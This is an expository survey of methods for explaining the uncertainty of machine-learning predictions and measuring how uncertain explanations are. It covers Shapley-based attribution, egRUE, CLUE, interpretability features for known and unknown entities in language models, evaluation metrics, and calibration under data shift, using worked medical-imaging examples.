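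This shortcut changes the meaning of the result. Suppose a single test settles every diagnosis, and half the patients have the disease. The uncertainty is 1 bit without the test and 0 with it, so the original definition gives the test a value of −1. The shortcut uses the full classifier, which always has the test result and is therefore certain about every patient. Its average entropy is 0 whether or not we fix this patient's result, so the test gets a value of 0. The original definition shows which features most reduce the model's uncertainty about the patient, while the shortcut shows which features make this patient more or less uncertain than the average patient. The shortcut's answer is probably closer to what a radiologist with a difficult scan wants to know.

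Both versions have the usual drawbacks of Shapley methods, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge. With 40 features, for instance, calculating the exact value for one feature requires evaluating more than 500 billion combinations of the other features.

### Features that cause uncertainty together

The members of an ensemble may disagree about a combination of features, and a list with one number per feature hides this. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, run an ordinary feature attribution on each member and then compute how the results vary together across the ensemble. For features i and j, the contribution is the covariance

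C(i, j) = average over members of (aᵢ − āᵢ)(aⱼ − āⱼ),

where aᵢ is the credit that one member's attribution gives to feature i, and āᵢ is the average credit over all members.

The two ensemble members' predictions of a tumour's width, 10 mm and 14 mm, have a variance of 4. An explanation might credit 6 mm of the first prediction to the tumour's outline and 4 mm to its brightness, and 9 mm and 5 mm of the second. The outline's credits each lie 1.5 from their average, so the outline alone contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance. Brightness alone contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The covariance between the two is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which counts twice, once for each order of the pair. The total is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 4. These terms always add up to the full variance if each member's credits add up to its prediction.

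Bley and colleagues used the method on an ensemble that forecasts German electricity prices. When a storm brought very strong winds in February 2020, the forecasts became uncertain. The combination of high renewable output and low demand around midnight contributed strongly to this uncertainty. This led the researchers to examine the difference between demand and renewable output, which energy markets already track. Over the whole month, uncertainty rose as this difference fell. A ranking of single features would have made this relationship harder to see.

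A table with an entry for every pair of features is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues also reduce it to one number per feature. They either drop the joint terms, leaving 2.25 and 0.25 in the tumour example, or split them equally, giving 3 and 1. To compare the two methods, they replaced features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the uncertainty fell. Across seven datasets, the average score was 0.269 without the joint terms and 0.284 with them, where lower is better. Applying the same attribution technique directly to the variance gave 0.288. Bley and colleagues suggest joint effects hold only close to the original input, so they become unreliable once several features have changed.

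Even so, dropping the joint terms can indicate uncertainty where there is none. Suppose the outline contributes 7 mm and brightness 3 mm to one member's prediction, and the reverse is true for the other member. Both predict 10 mm, so the variance is 0. But each feature's own term is 4, so without the negative joint terms that cancel them, the total would be 8.

### An estimate that comes in parts

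Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, take a different approach. Their estimate, egRUE, is already a sum with one part for each feature, so it needs no separate method to divide it up. It also addresses a gap that Schiller identified in 2025, when none of the six methods in a comparison had served healthcare. It works as follows:

1. Train the prediction model, along with a decoder that rebuilds the patient's record from the model's internal summary of it.
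2. For a new patient, measure the gap between each feature's true value, xⱼ, and its rebuilt value, x̂ⱼ.
3. Use a feature attribution method called expected gradients to find each feature's share of the influence on the prediction, wⱼ. The shares add up to 1.
4. Multiply each gap by its share and add up the results: U = Σⱼ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|.

The reasoning is that the decoder rebuilds a patient's data poorly when the patient differs from those in the training data, and that a poorly rebuilt feature matters more if the prediction depends on it.

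In Wang and colleagues' example, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. The prediction's uncertainty is 0.916, of which 0.48 comes from smoking, 0.24 from his sex, 0.11 from alcohol and 0.07 from his age. An oncologist said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that "we must know how much he smokes".

The oncologist supplied most of that insight. The 0.48 means only that the prediction relied on the smoking entry and that the decoder rebuilt the entry poorly. A weak decoder could also cause that. Still, the number led the oncologist to a sensible question, and a hospital could test the answer by recording how much its patients smoke.

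The formula can miss one kind of uncertainty. Suppose thousands of patients in the training data have identical records, and half of them have cancer. The decoder can rebuild such a record almost perfectly, so U is close to 0 even though a patient with that record has a 50% chance of cancer. Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of U, but the proof assumes a well-trained model with invertible layers. The bound can't hold for these patients, because it would require the prediction error to be close to 0 too.

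egRUE was good at picking out wrong predictions. The usual measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. On retinal scans, egRUE scored 0.786 and the next best method, a deep ensemble, scored 0.757. On tables of patient data, egRUE had little or no advantage over the plain entropy of the model's prediction. It scored 0.835 against 0.814 for lung cancer, a difference well within the variation between runs, and both scored 0.812 for colorectal cancer.

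### Uncertainty in language models

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains a model's uncertainty in sentences that point to the conflict between sources. A list of numbers per word would not help a fact-checker much in such cases. The method is called CLUE but is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name.

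Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds, and one passage reports fewer colds among people who take it while another reports no difference. The language model assigns a probability of 50% to "supported", 40% to "refuted" and 10% to "neutral". The entropy is 1.36 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers. The method then uses the model's attention, the mechanism that links words in different places, to find pairs of phrases that the model connected strongly. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then receives the three most important pairs and uses them to write an explanation of its uncertainty that refers to them.

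One weakness of the method is that it picks out phrases that mattered for the model's answer, which may not be the phrases that made it uncertain. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the explanations matched the uncertainty. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the text, measured how much each one changed the entropy, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. When they only prompted a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation between entropy change and mention was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. Adding the phrase pairs to the prompt gave correlations that were never negative. An extra step that steered the model's attention towards those phrases raised the correlation to 0.10 in one of the better cases, which is still weak. Even the best explanations covered fewer than half of the phrase pairs in the prompt.

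Other researchers look inside the model instead of asking it to explain itself. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active almost only for known names such as LeBron James, and another for unknown ones such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. The same two features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

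These features affect what the model does. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse to answer almost every time, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but it reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in two larger models. They also required a change about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they may exaggerate the feature's role in ordinary use.

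Researchers at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found what they call primitive "metacognitive" circuits, which track the limits of the model's knowledge. In the circuit for names, the model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress this refusal. On this account, a model may make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the facts.

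Experiments that change an internal feature give better evidence of a cause than a ranking of input features does. However, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and both studies used models from 2024. A model may also recognise a name without knowing the answer. If it recognises LeBron James but gets his birthday wrong, the "known entity" feature would explain why it answered at all, but not how unsure it should have been.

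### How researchers score these explanations

Until recently, most studies of uncertainty attribution used their own tests, so the studies were hard to compare. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* proposes eight metrics for five properties. Four of the properties come from research on ordinary explanations, and the fifth, conveyance, is new.

| Property | What a good attribution does | How to measure it |
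|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ranks highest the features that drive the model's uncertainty | Replace features from the top of the ranking down and record how fast uncertainty falls |
| Consistency | Stays the same for the same input | Repeat the calculation with different random numbers |
| Continuity | Changes little when the input changes little | Compare the change in attribution with a small change in input |
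| Compactness | Gives most of the credit to a few features | Compute the entropy of the shares |
| Conveyance | Reflects uncertainty that enters through a feature | Disturb a feature and see whether it rises in the ranking, or compare the attribution with a mathematical approximation |

The paper applied these metrics to Bley and colleagues' method, without the joint terms, combined with several techniques for attributing each prediction. It used a table of wine-quality data and images of handwritten digits. The metrics often disagreed. On the wine data, a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling ranked the features almost independently from one run to the next, with a rank correlation close to 0, compared with about 0.97 for techniques that use the network's gradients. Yet SHAP had the best score for continuity. Disturbing a feature raised its rank with the gradient techniques on the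 wine data, but lowered it with every technique on the digits. The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated.

The test of correctness, which most earlier studies used, is flawed because replacing a feature can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and this can add uncertainty instead of removing it. The attribution techniques largely agreed about which cases scored well on this test on the wine data, with a correlation of 0.82, but hardly at all on the digit data, where the correlation was 0.04.

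*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* concludes that researchers should use several metrics, because each captures a different aspect of quality. That is sensible, but the metrics may sometimes disagree because one of them doesn't work. A continuity score that favours near-random rankings is probably an example. Two datasets and one attribution method are too few to settle which metrics to keep.

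### When the estimate is wrong

An attribution can score well on correctness even if the uncertainty estimate is badly wrong, because the test compares the attribution only with the model's own uncertainty. The main objection to these methods is that an attribution inherits every error in the estimate it explains. For Shapley values, this follows from arithmetic, because if the estimate is the true uncertainty plus an error, each feature's value is its true value plus its share of the error.

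In the example with the specks and the family history, suppose the classifier is overconfident when it has both features, and the true uncertainty is 0.7 bits instead of 0.2. The correct values are then −0.25 for the specks and +0.05 for the family history. The attribution gave −0.5 and −0.2, so the family history appeared to reduce the uncertainty when it slightly increased it.

*Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions* (Abeyrathna and Hafver, 2025) shows how this can happen with real data. The study used a model made of short logical rules to classify 250 companies as bankrupt or not. A randomised version made 100 predictions for each company, and the result counted as uncertain if between 20% and 80% of them were for bankruptcy. Another model then learned the rule that uncertainty is high when a company's competitiveness is average. But 52 of the 56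 companies with average competitiveness had not gone bankrupt, so a good model should have been about 93% confident that such a company would survive. The randomised model instead leaned towards bankruptcy for those 52, with low confidence. The rule correctly describes when the model is uncertain, but someone who took it as a fact about companies would wrongly conclude that those with average competitiveness are hard to predict.

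The problem is worse when a model is confidently wrong, because there is little or no uncertainty to explain. If all the members of an ensemble rely on the scanner's label, for instance, no uncertainty is attributed to any feature. *Getting a CLUE* generated explanations only for roughly the most uncertain 20% of cases, so a confident mistake would not have received one.

One reply is that these explanations are supposed to describe the model, including its faults, so they can reveal those faults. The bankruptcy rule was short enough for Abeyrathna and Hafver to check against the data, which is how they found the 52 companies. They count it as a success that the rule led them to where two versions of their model disagreed. This seems right for a developer looking for faults, but a doctor who sees one patient's explanation usually has no such data to check it against.

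Another reply is that researchers have tested estimates and explanations together in cases where they knew the true cause:

- Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in four public datasets, and their method gave that feature large values. In simulated data where five features determined the average outcome and five others determined its spread, the method separated the two groups.
- Bley and colleagues trained one ensemble to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people in glasses, and another without hats. The attributions pointed to the glasses and the hats, and did so much less after further training on the missing pictures. However, the researchers chose the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most, so these were favourable cases.
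- *Getting a CLUE* fitted a generative model to real data, treated it as the truth, and trained a classifier on artificial data from it. The researchers could then check whether a suggested change reduced the true uncertainty as well as the classifier's. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1, CLUE scored about 0.27 on handwritten digits, against 0.67 for a single step in the fastest direction. On the law-school data, which have only four features, a rival method that masks features did better than CLUE.

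These tests show that the methods can find a cause when the model's uncertainty responds to it, but not whether the uncertainty responds to the causes that matter in a hospital. That depends on how reliable the uncertainty estimate is. Watson and colleagues' method lets developers choose the estimate, so a better one would also improve the explanations. egRUE avoids the errors that a separate attribution step might add, but any errors in its estimate remain.

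If an attribution traces the classifier's uncertainty about the 32-year-old to her age, the hospital can test this by adding scans of younger women to the training data and retraining. It should check the error rate for these women as well as the uncertainty, because retraining could make the classifier more confident about them without making it more accurate. In Bley and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose, but accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats.

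## How certain are the explanations themselves?

An explanation can be much less certain than the prediction it explains. Two classifiers may both give a woman an 80% probability of cancer, yet her family history may have raised that figure in one and lowered it in the other. Even with a single classifier, running the explanation software twice can produce different lists of features.

Explanation uncertainty is how much an explanation would change if the data, the model or the explanation method changed. Researchers measure it in several ways, each of which captures only some of the reasons for the variation. They have also tested whether uncertainty about a prediction can be used to flag an unreliable explanation with little computation. On some datasets it can, but on others the relationship is weak or even reversed.

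### Why one prediction can have several explanations

Suppose a hospital trains three models on the same data from different random starting points. All three give one woman an 80% probability of cancer, and 10% when given none of her features. Their attributions, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Model | Specks | Family history | Age | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | +20 | 0 | 70 |
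| B | +55 | −5 | +20 | 70 |
| C | +45 | +10 | +15 | 70 |

The radiologist reads that the mother's breast cancer raised the woman's risk by 20 points if the hospital installs model A, but lowered it by 5 points if the hospital installs model B. This disagreement can't be seen in the predictions, because the three models make identical predictions and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero. Such disagreements are likely when features carry overlapping information. If older women in the hospital's data more often have a relative with breast cancer, a model can rely on either age or family history and predict about equally well.

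Real networks can differ in this way too. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) gives an example in which two image classifiers correctly identify a dog as a bull mastiff. The snout is an important part of the explanation for one classifier, but its importance is uncertain in the explanation for the other.

The explanation software can add variation of its own. LIME, a widely used attribution method, makes many randomly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the classifier on each. It then approximates the results with a simple sum in which each feature adds a fixed number of points, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Those points are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, a second run gives somewhat different points. Versions of SHAP that rely on sampling have the same problem.

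Slight noise in a scan can also change how an explanation ranks the features without changing the prediction. Two explanation methods can give different results for the same model and scan, even with unlimited computing, because they measure different things. The contribution SHAP assigns to each feature depends on how it fills in missing features, while gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the features that are present.

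The remedies differ as well. Making more copies reduces LIME's sampling noise, but it would leave models A and B just as far apart.

### Measuring the spread

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP to measure the effect of sampling noise. These versions treat the classifier's output for each altered copy as LIME's sum of points plus an error, and calculate which point values are plausible given all the outputs. Each feature then gets a credible interval, a range that contains its value with a stated probability. In one example with data on criminal defendants, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that the most important feature was unclear. With 2,000 copies, it was clearly the defendant's sex.

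Slack and colleagues tested their method by calculating 95% intervals from 100 copies and counting how often these contained the value from 10,000 copies. Across 13 tests on tables and images, the share was between 91% and 97% for LIME and between 88% and 98% for SHAP, close to the 95% target. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the width takes about four times as many copies. The number needed also varies greatly between cases. For images of the digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and reached 20,000 at stricter ones.

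These intervals describe one fixed classifier. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) instead treat the network's weights as uncertain. For photographs, they used Monte Carlo dropout to draw 100 versions of a network, made a heatmap of important pixels for each version, and computed percentiles of each pixel's credit across the heatmaps. A map of the 5th percentile is a cautious explanation, because a pixel with positive credit there has positive credit in about 95% of the heatmaps.

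In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, the ordinary heatmap also assigned credit to a lamppost. The lamppost's credit was negative at the 5th percentile and positive at the 95th, so it counted towards "castle" in some versions of the network and against it in others. In the hospital example, a similarly cautious list would keep the specks, whose lowest value is +45, and drop the family history, whose lowest is −5.

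*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) summarises the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Across models A, B and C, it is 0.08 for the specks and 1.2 for the family history. The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero, as it is for a feature with credits of +1, 0 and −1, even though that feature barely matters to any of the models.

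The spread among retrained models can also greatly understate the uncertainty about which features matter in the world. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this on artificial data whose true feature importances they knew. The data had three features, two of them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. Intervals from refitting the model 100 times were supposed to contain a feature's true importance 95% of the time, but did so only 51% of the time. In one case, the outcome depended only on the first feature, and the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance. The fitting method penalises large coefficients, which favours splitting the credit between near-identical features, so the refitted models probably all shared the same error.

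Marx and colleagues propose several better intervals. One of them adapts conformal prediction:

1. Draw a model at random from a prior, which is a distribution over the models one considers plausible in advance. Treat this model as the truth.
2. Use it to generate new labels for the real inputs, and train a model on those labels in the usual way.
3. Measure the gap between the explanation of the "true" model and the explanation of the trained one.
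4. Repeat this, say, 100 times, and find a gap that is large enough to cover about 95% of the results. Put an interval of that size around the explanation of the model trained on the real data.

On the artificial data, these intervals contained the truth 96% of the time but were about four times as wide as the ones from refitting. Another of the methods, which needs no prior, gave intervals that always contained the truth but were nearly four times as wide as these.

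Marx and colleagues also used the conformal method to test the effect of more data. They trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and explained how each one classified the same image of a 2. The uncertainty about each pixel's credit fell as the training set grew, and was negligible with 10,000 digits. This result may not apply to explanations in general. On a table of protein data, the intervals were too wide to show which features mattered most.

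The right interval depends on the question. Marx and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model and learning about the world. A hospital that has installed model A and wants to know why it gave this woman 80% is auditing. It needs to reduce the sampling noise for model A and can ignore models B and C. A researcher who wants to know whether family history helps to predict cancer needs the wider intervals, though even those would not show that family history causes cancer.

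Computing hundreds of explanations for each patient is slow, so Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, tested a shortcut. If a feature's credit changes by 2 points for each extra millimetre of tumour, a measurement error of 1 mm should produce an error of about 2 points in the credit. For many features at once, the formula is

Var(e) ≈ σ² J Jᵀ,

where e is the explanation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, and J is a table of slopes showing how much each part of the explanation changes with each input.

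Chiaburu and colleagues compared this formula with simulations on handwritten digits and car fuel consumption data. When they added noise to the weights in the network's last layer, the formula and the simulations agreed for all five explanation methods. When they added noise to the inputs instead, the results depended on the method and the data. The formula and the simulations agreed for Occlusion, a method that covers part of the input and measures the change in output. For two gradient methods on the car data, both gave a spread of roughly zero when the noise was small. For the gradient methods on digits, the simulated spread stopped shrinking below a certain noise level, although the formula predicted that it would keep shrinking.

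The last two outcomes seem to come from ReLU units, a common component of neural networks that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The output of a network built from these units is made of straight pieces that meet at sharp corners. Suppose a classifier's output is flat for clusters of specks up to 5 mm wide and then rises by 10 points per millimetre. At 4.9 mm the slope is 0, and the formula gives that slope no uncertainty. But if the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, there is about a 31% chance that the true width is over 5 mm, where the slope is 10. Removing the ReLU units from the digit network made the plateau disappear. It is therefore risky to use a formula that relies on slopes when the explanations are also slopes.

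### Does a doubtful prediction have a doubtful explanation?

The uncertainty of a prediction does not always indicate the uncertainty of its explanation. Models A, B and C, for example, make the same prediction for different reasons. There is still some reason to expect a link, because scarce training data do little to constrain a model, so its predictions may be uncertain and its explanations may change sharply from one patient to the next. Such a link would be useful because the uncertainty of a prediction often takes much less computation to estimate than that of an explanation.

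The most favourable evidence comes from Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest using epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to explain, or which ones need a method that takes more computation. In their set-up, estimating uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout takes 50 runs of the model per case, while LIME takes 5,000. Skipping LIME for the most uncertain half of the cases would therefore reduce the total number of model runs to about 51% of what explaining every case with LIME requires.

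Mikriukov and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between epistemic uncertainty and the stability of explanations across four datasets and five types of model, including a correlation of exactly −1 on photographs of tomato leaves. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they average over up to 100 cases at each noise level and then correlate the averages across three to seven levels. Noise raises uncertainty and makes explanations less stable, so the correlation could be close to −1 even if uncertainty did not help identify which individual explanations were unreliable.

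Their tests on individual cases are more convincing. They divided each of three datasets into groups of cases with low, medium and high uncertainty, added noise to 50 cases from each group, and checked how much SHAP's ranking of the features changed. In all three datasets, explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group.

In another test, they counted an explanation as stable if its rankings before and after adding noise had a correlation of at least 0.7. The middle column below is calculated from the precision and recall they report.

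| Dataset | Stable explanations among all cases | Stable explanations after skipping the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |

For beans and rice, the filter removed nearly all the unstable explanations, although it also discarded about 40% of the stable ones. For wine it helped much less. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the subjective quality ratings make the model uncertain about nearly every wine, so the filter has little difference in uncertainty to use. With a neural network and LIME, explanations for the least uncertain 30% of wine cases were even slightly less stable, with an average stability score of 0.722 compared with 0.747 for all cases.

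Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that low uncertainty indicates more faithful explanations, but their evidence is weaker. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and found that predictions changed more when uncertainty was low. They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a probability of 99% and 0.4 for 60%. If replacing the features moves both predictions to 50%, the log-odds change more than ten times as much for the first as for the second, even if both explanations are equally good. A fairer test would also replace randomly chosen features in the same cases and compare the results.

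In a second experiment, they retrained models on data with added features of pure noise. When uncertainty was high, SHAP attributed more of the predictions to the noise. But the models may have used the noise in those cases, which would make the explanations faithful.

Zhu and colleagues' procedure withholds explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, but they provide little evidence for that step. They illustrate it with the most uncertain case from a table of glass samples and the most uncertain image from a set of handwritten digits. Both explanations made little sense, but two extreme examples can't show where a hospital should set its threshold.

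They tested the other part of their procedure, which uses aleatoric uncertainty to choose the type of explanation, on ten tables of data. With their preferred estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, higher uncertainty went with a closer counterfactual in all ten, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This partly follows from how the estimate is made, because it uses the labels of a case's seven nearest neighbours. If those labels are mixed, there must be a nearby training case with a different label, and they use such a case as the counterfactual. An estimate from a random forest, which doesn't have this problem, gave correlations from −0.69 to +0.30.

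Zhu and colleagues measured how much SHAP feature attributions changed when they altered the input slightly. Higher aleatoric uncertainty usually went with less stable attributions, but on three of the ten datasets the neighbour-based estimate of uncertainty gave the opposite result. Excluding the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty often raised the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability. It rose from −0.31 to 0.52 on a wine dataset, but on the breast-cancer data the random forest's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.07. The benefit seems to depend on both the dataset and the method of estimating uncertainty.

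Results on language data are less encouraging. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) tested five language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters. They added seven kinds of noise to the text, such as typing errors, synonyms and blanked-out words, altering up to 95% of the words. They compared explanations from four gradient-based methods with the words that human annotators had marked as important. If high uncertainty were a sign of a poor explanation, the explanations should have agreed less with the annotators as uncertainty rose.

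For film reviews, explanations agreed less with the annotators as epistemic uncertainty rose, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.38 when the noisy texts were included. Agreement instead rose with uncertainty on the other two datasets, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.17 for Twitter posts labelled by sentiment and between 0.10 and 0.45 for hate speech. On those two datasets, a filter that withheld explanations for uncertain predictions would have tended to remove the ones that agreed better with the annotators.

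Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on noisy social-media text made the models better at finding the important words when they were uncertain. But they found that some kinds of noise made models more confident about hate speech while making the explanations worse, which could produce the same correlation. The film-review result comes from only 62 annotated reviews, and all the correlations exclude texts the model misclassified.

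These results don't contradict Mikriukov and colleagues' tests, because agreement with annotators is a different property from stability. Agreement measures plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. An annotator may mark "awful" in a review that the model classified by the word "sequel". Marjanović and colleagues found that disturbing the words people had marked generally harmed the models most, so the models probably relied on many of them. But this finding is an average, so it doesn't show which words a model used in a particular review.

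An unstable explanation might also warn of a bad prediction. Marjanović and colleagues found that some kinds of noise reduced models' accuracy without making them much less confident, and that explanations were often less stable under the same kinds of noise. Prabhushankar and AlRegib measure how much a heatmap changes when it explains why the network chose its answer over different alternatives. When a prediction was wrong, the uncertain part of the image often overlapped the part the explanation highlighted. A hospital could use such signs to choose scans for a second look, but it would first have to check that these signs accompany errors on its own patients' scans.

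### Stable explanations that are unfaithful

An explanation with a narrow interval is stable but may still be unfaithful to the model. Slack and colleagues' method illustrates this. In the earlier example of a two-feature classifier, suppose LIME gives the four combinations of specks and family history equal weight. The best-fitting sum then starts at 5% and adds 50 points for the specks and 20 for the family history. It predicts 5% with neither, 55% with the specks alone, 25% with the family history alone and 75% with both. The classifier gives 10%, 50%, 20% and 80%, so each prediction is off by 5 points.

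With enough altered copies, the intervals around the 50 and the 20 shrink almost to nothing, but the 5-point errors remain. The radiologist would see two very precise numbers and no sign that the specks and the family history reinforce each other. Slack and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their method reports the remaining error as a separate figure, and a display that shows only the intervals would omit that figure, which is the one that bears on faithfulness.

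Some explanations are stable because they hardly depend on what the model has learned. Chiaburu and colleagues cite experiments by Adebayo and others in which certain widely used methods produced similar heatmaps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such a heatmap could have a very narrow uncertainty interval across retrained models. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro found that Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, gave explanations with low uncertainty. This low uncertainty would count in the method's favour only if other tests showed that its heatmaps reflect what the network computes.

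Slack and colleagues hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation had marked as most important, then asked 31 people to identify the digits. The error rate was 30.7% when the researchers chose the explanations by their own measure of uncertainty and 25.7% when they used LIME's usual measure of fit. The more certain explanations therefore marked parts that people need to recognise a digit, but the network may have relied on other parts.

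An unstable explanation can also be faithful. If a classifier's output changes direction at 5 mm, an accurate explanation has to change there too, and smoothing it would hide that change. Similarly, the lists for models A, B and C could all be correct, and the spread between them would then reflect a real difference between the models.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with what the model does. If the hospital suspects that model A relies on the label that one scanner prints on its images, it can cover the label and run the model again. If the probability falls from 80% to 30%, the label mattered, even if the explanation software ranked the specks first in each of a thousand runs.

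## When can an uncertainty estimate be relied on?

An uncertainty estimate is reliable only for cases similar to those it has been tested on, and even then it can be good on average but have large errors in some cases. The usual test is calibration, but a classifier can pass it and still be useless. Calibration also tends to worsen when the data change, and a provider can deliberately distort a model's confidence.

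### Calibrated but useless

The program that gives every woman a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated because it always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. Researchers often detect such programs with a proper scoring rule, which Bhatt and colleagues describe as a test of calibration and accuracy together. A scoring rule penalizes each forecast according to the outcome. It is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe.

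The Brier score is proper. Suppose a fraction q of the women in a group have cancer, and a classifier gives each of them a probability p. Their average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures miscalibration and is 0 only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, but it is small for groups in which almost everyone or almost no one has cancer. A classifier can therefore lower its score by sorting women into groups with very different risks, which the base-rate program never does.

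Log loss is another proper scoring rule. It is −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the classifier gives a 0.2% risk to a woman who has cancer, the log loss is 6.2, while the Brier penalty for one woman can't exceed 1.

The table compares the base-rate program with a classifier that assigns a 20% risk of cancer to 40 of 1,000 women and a risk of about 0.2% to the other 960. Eight of the 40 and two of the 960 have cancer, so both programs are perfectly calibrated.

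| | 1% for every woman | 20% for 40 women, 0.2% for 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0084 |
| Log loss | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Loss from the hospital's decisions | 990 | 232 |

The last row uses the earlier rule, in which a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms and the hospital calls back every woman whose estimated risk is above 1/101. The base-rate program gives every woman a risk of 1%, which is just over that threshold, so the hospital calls back all 1,000 and has 990 false alarms. The other classifier leads to 32 false alarms and two missed cancers. Its loss is less than a quarter as large, but its Brier score is only 15% lower. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but the difference between two scores may be a poor guide to how much a particular hospital would gain.

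### When the data change

Calibration usually gets worse on data unlike the model's training data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured this for satellite images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 existing image networks, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was about 4 points. At the third level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. Calibration error rose to 24 points for networks first trained on everyday photographs and to 40 points for those first trained on satellite images, and nearly all of it was overconfidence.

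One possible reason is that the satellite networks' internal activity changed less when cloud covered the image, so the classifier on top received almost the same input as before and kept almost the same confidence. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because the evidence is correlational and one satellite network, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its activity also changed little. Retraining whole networks for the task might give different results.

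Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for miscalibration, did not help. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which lowers every confidence if the number is above 1 and raises it if the number is below 1. Developers choose the number on held-out cases, but choosing it on clean images left the 40-point error at 40 points. Selective prediction also helped little, since refusing to answer for the least confident 10% of images under the heaviest cloud hardly raised accuracy on the rest. Picking the network with the best calibration on clean images didn't solve the problem either, because that ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud.

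*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an exception to the usual pattern. Three newer image networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, and their calibration improved as the researchers corrupted the images. Suppose a model is 90% accurate but only 80% confident. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and doesn't change its confidence, the model becomes perfectly calibrated. If its developers had first raised its confidence to 90%, the same shift would have left it 10 points overconfident. Something similar happened with a network called EVA, whose calibration error at the highest level of corruption was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

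Calibration can get much worse when a model is used on data unlike its training data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 points for uncorrected models trained on photographs and tested on sketches. The correction it proposes often brought the error below 15 points, which is still too much for a radiologist who needs to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

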